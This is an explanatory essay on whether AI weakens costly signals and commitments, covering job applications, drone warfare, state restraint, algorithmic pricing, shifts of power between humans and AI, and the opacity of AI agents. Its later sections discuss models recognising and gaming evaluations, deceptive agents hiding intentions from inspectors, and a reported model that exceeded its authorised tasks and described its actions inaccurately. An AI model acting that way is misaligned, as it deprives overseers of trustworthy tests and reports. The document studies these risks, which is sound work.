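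Both models depend on how well AI imitates the signal, so an obvious answer is to use evidence that AI cannot easily produce. Vaccari calls this a hard signal and gives the example of a supervised work trial. Universities and professional bodies have similar reasons to supervise candidates. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a field experiment at a British university in which examiners failed to spot 94% of AI-written exam answers. From March 2026, the ACCA, an accountancy body, moved its session exams to test centres where these were available.

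With supervision, the work is again harder for less able candidates, because they cannot hand it to a machine. But supervision takes staff and time, and few employers could run a trial for each of 63 applicants.

### Soldiers, drones and resolve

States also use costly signals to show what they will fight for. During the Cold War, the United States kept soldiers in Germany as a "tripwire". In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *The coming revolution of drone warfare* (2015), the political scientist Amy Zegart explains that this deployment put 200,000 American lives at risk. A Soviet invasion would have killed many of the soldiers and drawn the United States into the war. An American leader who did not mean to defend Europe would hardly have accepted that risk.

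A force of drones would be a weaker tripwire because a government can lose a hundred machines without grieving families demanding a response. A half-hearted government would send drones as readily as a determined one, so by Spence's rule sending them is a poor signal of resolve. An opponent might even take the choice of drones as a sign that the government did not think the issue was worth a soldier's life.

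Zegart replies that opponents now doubt whether a country will keep fighting, rather than whether it will start. "The true test of political resolve is not initiating combat but sustaining it," she writes in a passage quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015). Opponents of the United States used to expect pressure to bring the troops home to grow with time. Drones have no families to press for their return, and she suggests that AI and automatic refuelling could keep them flying for as long as it takes to win.

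The threat game from the start shows how weapons that reduce the threatener's losses can weaken a signal while strengthening a threat. The threatener lost 0.5 by punishing a refusal, so nobody believed the threat. Suppose that it would also lose 0.1 in reputation by backing down. With soldiers, it would still lose 0.5 by punishing, so it would do so only if it had some further reason to fight. If drones cut that loss to 0.05, punishing is better than backing down even for a half-hearted threatener. The target then learns less about how much the threatener cares, but it also has less need to know, because the threatener would punish either way.

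This reasoning fails if the target can hit back and make the fighting costly again. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that Zegart expects drones to help at least when a state that has them confronts one that does not. Her article *Cheap fights, credible threats* also draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers, which found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. Officers' opinions are weaker evidence than governments' behavior under threat, but they count against the idea that only costly threats are convincing.

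Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto reach the opposite conclusion for counterterrorism. In the abstract printed in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they argue that drones do terrorists serious harm but make it harder to send clear threats and assurances of restraint. A threat works only if the target expects to be safer by complying. Someone under constant surveillance by an enemy who can strike at little risk may doubt that the strikes would ever stop. Low-risk force can therefore make a threat easier to believe but the accompanying promise of restraint harder to believe.

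Most of this debate concerns remotely piloted drones. AI would extend their endurance and further reduce the need for people. Giving a machine authority to launch is a separate step because it ties the state's hands.

### Four kinds of cost

Whether AI weakens a signal depends partly on when the sender incurs the cost and what that cost depends on. Quek (2020) used these two questions in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* to add two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

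| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from conflict | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | Building facilities to test AI models |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | Keeping account of the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters before a threatened war | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |
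| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Making a public threat | Publicly committing to test models |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a sender more believable when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs made a sender more believable than a free statement did.

Most of the examples involve money, equipment or reputation, so a language model cannot produce them in seconds as it can a cover letter. But the gap in cost between careful and careless companies still matters. An AI company wants its models to work, so it may build test facilities even if it doesn't care about safety. A rival or regulator would learn whether the company cares about safety only from spending beyond what a careless company would spend anyway.

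### Can a state show restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four kinds of cost to a much harder case, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt whether AI will ever give one country that much dominance. But a rival that expects such dominance may attack first, so the United States would benefit from a believable promise. This is a commitment problem because the promise would have to hold after the balance of power had shifted.

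Sunk costs do not help a restrained state distinguish itself from an aggressive one. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 3 to either state, and the aggressive state would then also get a chance to dominate its rivals, which it values at another 10. The restrained state would accept a cost of up to 3 for a signal that prevented the attack, and the aggressive state would accept up to 13. In Spence's model, the less able worker doesn't send the signal because it costs more than it brings, but here the aggressive state has more reason to signal than the restrained one. Installment costs fail in the same way, because both states incur them whatever they do later.

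Tied hands could work if the aggressive state lost more than 10 by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties would be large enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other states usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation. Powerful AI could also make a country so rich that losing a sum that seems enormous today would hardly matter. Even a sincere government may give way to an aggressive one, or change its mind once it has the power.

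Congress could raise the domestic penalty by demanding a say before any attack, but uncrewed weapons make such a law harder to word. A failed 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

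Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and an aggressive state might try to take them back by force. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began. The proposal is far from current policy, and Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to accept anything like it today.

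A state might instead build only AI systems that could not or would not help it threaten other countries' survival. Rivals would then need evidence that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Cryptographic proof might provide some of the evidence about the known systems, but it would not show that there were no secret ones.

The problem becomes easier if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring such dominance, a 60% chance that the United States would get it and a 40% chance that it would then abuse it. Multiplying these gives a 12% risk of abuse. If the rival would attack at any risk above 10%, lowering the 40% to 30% would be enough to prevent an attack, since the risk would fall to 9%. Patell and Guest therefore think that several imperfect measures could help together, even though none would satisfy a rival who was sure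 of the danger. Some measures could also backfire, since special rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might make rivals think that such weapons were close.

### Money that a sender can lose

AI weakens displays of effort and skill as signals when the observer sees only the finished product, such as an essay or a job application. It has much less effect on signals for which the sender's loss comes later and depends on what the sender does.

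Suppose a freelancer offers to forfeit $200 if she fails to finish a job. The offer costs an able worker who fails 5% of the time $10 on average, and a less able worker who fails half the time $100. If employers pay $40 more to workers who make the offer, only the able worker gains by making it. A language model can draft the offer for the less able worker, but it can reduce her average loss only by helping her finish more jobs, which would make her more reliable, as the employer wanted.

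The same deposit would work between two AI agents, though their principals would usually have to provide the money. Someone must also hold the deposit and decide whether the sender has kept its word. For a freelance job, the platform can do both. Patell and Guest's dominant state would be much harder to hold to its promise, because it might be strong enough to take the deposit back.

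## Does the speed of AI make promises harder to trust?

Patell and Guest's dominant state could take back its deposit because AI had made it stronger after it made its promise. Fast growth in power can give a party new reasons to break a promise. Fast decisions cause a separate problem because they leave a party less time to explain itself, read the response and change course.

### Time to back down

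A signal of resolve works only if the other side has time to notice it, interpret it and respond. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites military scholars who think President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. He had to learn this from how Soviet leaders reacted, because he could not infer it from the number of missiles.

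Limits such as coastlines divide a growing war into what Schelling called "finite steps". Each side shows a little more resolve at each step and can still back down before the next. Suppose a dispute has ten such steps and a leader needs an hour to decide whether to continue. If each step takes a day, the leader can reconsider after every one. If automated systems respond to each other once a second, all ten steps take ten seconds, and the leader can only decide whether to begin. A promise such as "we will stop here if you do" is of little use if the systems have taken the next step before anyone reads it.

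Haste is most dangerous when acting first brings an advantage. A passage from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), describes how railways and army reserves shaped the start of the First World War. Mobilisation was hard to stop once it had begun, and stopping was dangerous. Schelling thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and lose if it is slow. Neither side can then safely believe the other's promise to wait. AI-controlled weapons could have the same effect if a lead of a few minutes decided the outcome.

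Schelling also argued, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, that wars are caused by decisions, not by the accidents that may trigger them, so governments need to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. By this reasoning, the danger comes from letting a fast system take the decisive step. A government that uses AI only to read satellite images may gain time, because its leaders can spend the hour deciding instead of waiting for the analysis.

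A promise that a mistake will not happen again may do less to calm the other side when a machine made the mistake. Just Security mentions research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as shooting down an aircraft by accident. Some of them would retaliate to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

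### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automated traders in American markets reacted to one another faster than their owners could review what was happening. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studied the episode using records of individual trades in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, were among the first buyers. They later began passing the same contracts rapidly back and forth, which the official report called a "hot potato" effect, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised trading volume without adding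 buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells faster as volume rises.

By 2:45:28, the price had fallen 5.1%, and buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares fell further before they recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

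Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders worsened the crash by taking the last orders available at each price before slower traders could reach them, but did not cause it. The researchers recommended wider use of short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. The five-second pause was too short even for a telephone call, so it probably helped by interrupting the chain of reactions rather than by giving people time to think.

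The crash is limited evidence about bargaining, because the programs made no threats or promises for one another to believe. But it shows that programs following simple rules can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) mentions a smaller example from Amazon. One bookseller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's program set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and the book ended up at nearly $24 million. Two AI negotiators could fail similarly if each answered the other's demand with a slightly tougher one.

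Financial markets also have a remedy that rival states lack. The exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, and most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m. No authority can pause both sides' armies or undo an attack. States could agree in advance to pause their systems during a crisis, but each would have to trust the other to do so.

### How quick replies help promises

Speed can also make a promise easier to believe, because a partner who can respond quickly gives a cheater less time to profit. Suppose the players expect to repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and each promises to cooperate until the other defects and to defect from then on. A player who keeps the promise gets 3 in every round, while one who breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in each later round.

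The comparison depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of 1 unit received in the next round. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the players discount the future continuously at 10% a year, then δ = e^(−0.1*t*) for rounds *t* years apart. With one round every ten years, δ is 0.37 and cooperation fails. With one round a day, δ is 0.9997 and cooperation can hold easily. The players are equally patient in both cases, but a player who cheats in the daily game loses the benefits of cooperation much sooner. Cooperation can hold only if rounds are no more than about 6.9 years apart.

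People can already meet far more often than that, so AI's extra speed matters mainly when the temptation to cheat is larger. Someone who cheats here loses 2 in every later round. Those losses outweigh a one-off gain of up to about 19 if rounds come once a year, or up to about 7,300 if they come daily and each is still worth as much.

Speed also makes Schelling's instalments more practical. His two Red Cross donors could have AI agents pay in a thousand instalments of $1,000 each. However, neither instalments nor future rounds protect a party against a breach that ends the relationship, such as an attack that leaves it unable to respond.

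### When the evidence is noisy

The calculation above assumes that each player sees exactly what the other did. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who see only an unreliable sign of each other's conduct. A lower interest rate, which makes people value the future more, still helps them cooperate. But when the interest rate is already low, shortening the time between decisions makes cooperation harder, and so does reporting the evidence sooner. If the partners could observe each other perfectly, all three changes would have the same effect.

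Suppose two companies promise to send each other customers, but neither can see what the other tells people. On average, an honest partner sends three customers a day and a cheating partner sends one, at random times. A day without a customer is useful evidence of cheating, because it happens 5% of the time with an honest partner and 37% with a cheating one. A minute without a customer is almost no evidence, because it happens 99.8% of the time with an honest partner and 99.9% with a cheating one. A company that punished every empty minute would punish an honest partner almost immediately.

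The companies could instead judge each day as a whole and punish only a day with no customers. But if both can watch the count during the day, a company that has sent one customer by nine in the morning knows it has passed the day's test and can cheat until midnight. If they see the count only at the end of the day, the company can't know earlier whether it has passed, so it has a reason to stay honest all day.

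Fast AI agents could therefore damage cooperation by reacting to every small sign of bad faith. They could avoid some of this damage by acting quickly but judging each other at longer intervals, though a real cheat would then keep its gains until the next review. The best interval depends on how clear the evidence is and how much harm a breach can do in the meantime. For example, an agent can wait until evening to judge a missing customer, but it probably can't wait that long to respond to a cyberattack.

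### Fast prices as threats and promises

Pricing software gives some evidence of how speed affects credibility. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. The fastest firms quickly followed their slower rivals' price changes.

A weekly retailer that cuts its price on Sunday may win customers for only an hour before a fast rival responds, and then must keep the lower price until the following Sunday, so it has less reason to cut. The fast firm's threat to respond is believable because its software already responds to price cuts. The daily firm charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and the weekly firms charged about 30% more. In a model that Brown and MacKay fitted to these data, the differences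 in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

A later model, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), separates speed from commitment. One firm uses a pricing algorithm, and its rival sets prices to earn as much as possible in the current period. Speed lets the first firm respond before the rival can change its price again. Commitment prevents the first firm from rewriting its algorithm between periods. The table gives the results for two firms with the same costs and demand, at the extreme values of speed and commitment.

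| What the algorithm provides | Price of firm with algorithm | Rival's price | Profit of firm with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

With both speed and commitment, the algorithm combines a threat and a promise. If the rival charges 2.15, the firm will charge 1.93. If the rival charges anything else, the firm will immediately switch to whatever price is best for itself. Speed makes the threat effective because the rival has no time to profit from a cut. But once the rival charges 2.15, the firm could earn about 1.4 instead of 1.21 by breaking its promise and lowering its price to about 1.38. The rival believes the promise because the firm cannot change its algorithm in time. Speed alone raises prices only slightly, and most of the increase also requires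 commitment.

This credibility hurts customers. In this example, the rival charges 2.15, which is more than the price of 2 that each firm would charge if the two openly fixed prices together. The rival earns only 0.76, about as much as it would without the algorithm.

Some evidence from real markets also links pricing software to higher prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, who found that margins rose 28% in local markets with two competitors when both adopted the software. Prices did not change where a station had no local competitor, which suggests that the software changed how stations competed. Economists still dispute how far the result applies to other markets. Timing may also matter, since learning algorithms in the model from *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) are less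 likely to collude when they update prices at different times.

### When one side is growing stronger

Quick replies offer less protection against a partner whose strength is changing. Goldstein argues that shifts in power would make bargains between humanity and powerful AI systems unstable. He expects AI to grow stronger as developers add data and computing power, and some abilities may appear suddenly. AI systems may also help improve AI, which could speed up this growth. Humanity would then have reason to fear that AI could later take back any concession it made now.

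Suppose A is growing stronger and B is not. They divide a pot worth 1 in each of four periods. If they fight, the winner takes the pot for all remaining periods, but the war permanently destroys 20% of it. Neither side discounts the future. Once A is stronger, it concedes to B only what B could expect from fighting.

At first, each side has an even chance of winning, so B can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6 from an immediate war. If A's chance jumps to 0.9 after the first period, B can then expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a period from war, so A will concede no more than that. Even if A gave B the whole pot in the first period, B would get only 1 + 3 × 0.08 = 1.24 by waiting. B therefore attacks immediately, because 1.24 is less than 1.6, even though the two sides together lose 0.8 by fighting.

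The result changes if A's chance rises in smaller steps, to 0.63, 0.77 and then 0.9. In each period, B compares what it could expect from war now with what it could expect from war in the next period. It needs a large enough share of the present pot to make up the difference.

| Period | A's chance, sudden rise | Share B needs, sudden rise | A's chance, gradual rise | Share B needs, gradual rise |
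|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

With a sudden rise, no deal is possible in the first period because A would have to give B 1.36 out of a pot of 1. With a gradual rise, a deal exists in every period, even though A ends up just as strong. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon reached the same general conclusion, that rational parties may be able to reach deals during a continuous shift in power.

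A small promise would be enough to prevent the war in the sudden case. If A could bind itself to give B 0.2 in each later period instead of 0.08, B could get 1.6 by waiting and would have no reason to attack. A would get 2.4, instead of the 1.6 it could expect from war. But without some way to bind itself, A will be free to cut B's share to 0.08 in the second period. Even if A drove a less hard bargain and later agreed to split the savings from avoiding war equally, B would get 0.18 a period and 1.54 in all, which is still slightly too little to prevent an attack.

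Whether a deal is possible depends on B's initial chance of winning and how destructive war would be, as well as the size of the jump. If B had a 0.3 chance of winning at the start, it could expect 0.96 from an immediate war, and a deal would be possible even if A's chance later jumped to 0.9. A more destructive war would also make waiting more attractive. If war destroyed half the pot, B could expect 1 from fighting and up to 1.15 from waiting.

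A longer future makes bargaining harder because the winner of a war has more to gain. In the four-period example, A's chance of winning could rise by up to 0.25 after the first period without ruling out a deal, but with ten periods the limit would be about 0.08. A rise that looks gradual from year to year may therefore be too fast to allow a deal if the sides are fighting over control of a whole century and value its later years highly.

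Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, partly by restricting AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. He doubts that humans and AI could easily agree on such a limit, because even limited self-improvement would shift power. But the example suggests that a slow enough shift might leave room for a deal at each stage. The two sides would still need a way to check that the stronger side was keeping to the limit.

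### Is AI progress sudden or gradual?

Recent measurements differ on whether AI progress is accelerating. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated the length of tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Since 2024, that length had doubled about every 89 days, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The faster rate is roughly a 17-fold increase in a year. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of general capabilities had risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

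Particular abilities can change more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, reports that the best score by a leading model rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on its standard set-up. Hacking ability is more relevant to military power. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for hacking in February 2026, as a precaution, and named its first "Critical" model in September.

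None of these figures measures anyone's chance of winning a war. A country doesn't become twice as likely to win because its model can complete tasks twice as long. Military power also depends on factories, power plants and weapons, which usually take much longer to build than a new model takes to train. The overall trend in military power therefore looks more like the gradual rise in the example, but an important ability such as hacking could still improve suddenly. The speed of negotiation also matters, because if a treaty takes two years to agree, its terms may be out of date before anyone signs it.

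The argument also applies between states, such as the United States and its rivals in Patell and Guest's discussion. Governments feared such shifts long before AI. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from obtaining nuclear weapons. He also cites Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, on why rapid shifts are especially dangerous. They leave a declining state less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival. Even a rising state that sincerely means to keep the peace may have too little time to convince the other side.

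## Does the opacity of AI systems undermine their commitments?

Extra time helps a sincere party only if the other side can use it to learn something. AI systems are opaque, meaning that it is difficult to tell from outside what they will do and why. A negotiator could therefore study an AI agent's messages for a year and still not know what the agent would do once keeping its word put it at a disadvantage.

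### What the other side cannot see

Suppose a small manufacturer buys steel through a trading company's AI agent, and the agent promises to hold the price for twelve months. The manufacturer sees only the messages. It doesn't know which model wrote them, and the company could switch to a cheaper model next week without telling anyone. The manufacturer can't read the agent's instructions, which might be to promise anything that closes a sale. It may not know who the principal is, since the trading company could be acting for a client who never agreed to the promise.

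The trading company knows all this and could disclose it, but the manufacturer would need a way to check the disclosure. Even if the company published everything, a harder problem would remain. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which turn the text it receives into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Nobody writes a rule such as "keep agreed prices" into the weights, so nobody can look it up. Goldstein adds that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones they were tested in.

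Anyone who has a model's weights can run it to see how it responds to a particular message, but finding out how it responds in general is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^100 possible messages of only twenty pieces each, far too many to try. Researchers also have no general method for deriving a short and reliable description of a model's behavior from its weights.

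In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä compares the opacity of AI systems to a problem in biology. Researchers have mapped the connections between the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* but still cannot explain most of what the worm does. A reader objected that the map shows which cells connect but not how strongly, so nobody can run the worm's brain as a program. AI developers do have the connection strengths, so they can see what a system does in any situation they think of, but they may not think of the one that matters.

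Even a correct prediction of a program's output may not be enough to make a commitment believable. In his agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton imagined two robots that read each other's programs before each presses a button. Unless someone verifies that the output controls the button, a robot whose program chooses to cooperate may still defect. Similarly, an agent's promise to pay depends on the software that passes its decision to the bank.

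The agent may not know what it will do either. Leskelä defines the ability to commit as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future actions that it has, and she notes that an agent's picture of itself can be wrong. A model could then break a promise it made without intent to deceive.

### How much doubt spoils a commitment?

No check on an AI agent is likely to be perfect, so it matters how much error a commitment can withstand. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a small error defeats it. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

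| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to C is C, so both get 4.

Suppose instead that the leader moves first and the follower sees the move. If the leader plays S, the follower gets 2 by playing S and 1 by playing C, so it plays S and the leader gets 5. If the leader plays C, the follower plays C and the leader gets 4. The leader therefore commits to S.

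Now suppose the follower learns of the move from a report that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who was certain that the leader would play S would treat a report of C as a mistake and play S anyway. The leader could then get 6 instead of 5 by playing C, so the follower can't be certain of S in any equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player chooses at random, is for both to play C. The leader gets 4, as if it had never been able to commit. The same reasoning applies if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

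For an AI agent, the leader's move could be the company's choice of instructions, and the report could be an auditor's description of them. If customers were so sure what the instructions were that they ignored the auditor, the company could change the instructions without their noticing.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random. Bagwell had worked out the mixed equilibria of his example but gave them less weight. In one of them, if the report is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of C.

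When ε is 0.01, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be true (1% × 99%) or false (99% × 1%). At those odds the follower expects 2.5 from either reply, so it is willing to choose at random, and it plays S after 49% of such reports. The leader gets about 4.99 on average from either move, so it has no reason to change its plan.

| How often the report is wrong | How often the leader plays S | Leader's average payoff |
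|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 5.00 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 25% | up to 75% | 4.50 |
| 30% | 0% | 4.00 |

The table shows the leader's best equilibrium at each level of error. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that the high-commitment equilibrium exists only if the report is right at least 75% of the time. As accuracy falls toward that threshold, a commitment gradually loses value. Other games will have different thresholds.

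People seem to behave more as van Damme and Hurkens predict. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. In the last round, 19 of 20 leaders committed when the report was wrong 1% of the time, and 14 of 20 when it was wrong 10% of the time. Only 14 of 20 committed when the report was never wrong, which Huck and Müller attribute mainly to boredom.

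Other work gives some support to Bagwell. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler compared several models of how players learn or evolve in his example. Only one model always led to the commitment outcome, and in typical cases both sides settled on C.

The cost of checking causes a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost of observing the leader can make a commitment as useless as one that nobody can see. A follower who is sure what it will find has no reason to pay to check, so the leader can do as it likes. In that analysis, commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. This suggests that two AI agents that calculate very precisely could have more trouble than Huck and Müller's students, especially since examining a large model costs much more than reading a letter.

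### Testing an agent that can be copied

Opacity alone cannot rule out credibility, because human beings are opaque too and still make promises that others believe. Nobody can scan a rival's brain to find out whether he will honour a contract, and Leskelä points out that a snapshot of a salamander's brain wouldn't reveal its next move.

AI systems also have an advantage over human negotiators because they are easier to test. A developer can copy a model, put the copies in thousands of invented situations, including some where breaking a promise is profitable, and record what they do. A human negotiator would remember the earlier tests and soon guess the purpose of the later ones, but each copy of a model can start with no memory of the other tests.

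If a model would break a certain kind of promise once in 200 times, testing it in 1,000 staged cases would have about a 99% chance of revealing at least one breach.

Two AI systems could also test each other. A reader of Leskelä's post suggested that two neural networks might exchange their code, so that each could simulate the other in situations where it had a chance to betray its partner, without having to understand how it worked. Human negotiators cannot test each other this way, and neither can a person test a company's agent this way through a chat window.

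### When a model recognises the test

A staged case is good evidence only if the model behaves as it would in a real one, and many models can now tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about whether a record came from a test, then calculated how often the model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

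In each of the three companies' product lines, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they notice a test unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues also found that the tested models were more likely to judge a conversation real if a Claude model had taken part in it, so the scores partly reflect differences in style.

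Li and colleagues also cite evidence from 2025 that models notice tests without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In several experiments, researchers changed models' behavior on safety tests by strengthening or weakening the internal signals linked to test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

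The damage depends on what a deceptive model does when it is unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose it recognises each test with probability 0.9 and breaks its promise whenever it fails to recognise one. A single test would expose it only 10% of the time, but fifty independent tests would expose it about 99.5% of the time.

A more cautious model might break a promise only when it was nearly certain that the situation was real. It could pass all fifty tests, but it would also have to keep its word in every real case where it couldn't rule out a test. A tester who makes tests look like ordinary work can therefore improve a model's conduct without catching it. This helps least when the stakes are very large, because tests of such cases, such as whether an agent would seize control of a power grid, are hard to make convincing.

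### Can an inspector find an intention?

An inspector could instead look for signs of an intention that the model's behavior doesn't reveal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers find this reasoning a less reliable guide to the newest models than to earlier ones. Interpretability research tries to go further by studying the calculations inside the model.

Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose weights are public. They reused 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and others used in 2025. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts gave them a "direction" to look for when the model read other text. In every model, this signal distinguished real conversations from test questions with a score above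 0.7 at its best point in the network, on the same scale Li and colleagues used.

The models' answers revealed much less. For every model, a second AI system read the answers and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six, the correlation was no stronger than for a randomly chosen direction. But when Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal in some models, those models mentioned being tested more often.

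Interpretability research can show that a model carries information it doesn't mention, and that changing this information changes what it writes, but it cannot yet show that a promise is sincere. Whether a prompt looks like a test is a much simpler question than whether an agent will still hold the price of steel in November, as promised. The agent may have no settled plan for November when it makes the promise, and what it does then will depend on its instructions and circumstances at the time. An inspector may also miss deceit by looking for the wrong sign.

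An imperfect detector could still be useful. Suppose 5% of an agent's promises are insincere, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the sincere ones. If it does not flag a promise, the chance that the promise is insincere falls from 5% to about 0.6%. That might be enough for a steel contract, though not for a treaty on which a country's survival depended. However, about two thirds of the promises the detector flagged would be sincere.

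These figures assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the detector. Leskelä warns that an agent could secretly set up something elsewhere that will let it break its word, and then make itself easy to read. But a reader of her post thought that examining a large network might turn out to be easier than hiding an intention in it. The agent could then commit in advance to using the network that the other side had examined. Outsiders can't examine the leading commercial models this way because the companies keep the weights secret, so customers have to rely on what the developer reports.

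### Vouching for an agent

The manufacturer might trust the trading company instead of its agent, since the company has a reputation and a court can make it pay. But the company's promise that the agent will hold the price is no more reliable than the agent's obedience. If the company is 99% likely to be sincere and its agent follows instructions in 95% of deals, the agent will hold the price about 94% of the time. If the agent handles twenty deliveries, each with an independent 5% risk of disobedience, the chance that it follows instructions in all of them is only about 36%.

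A leading developer can be unable to vouch for its own model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The press reports give no failure rates, so it is unclear how often this happened.

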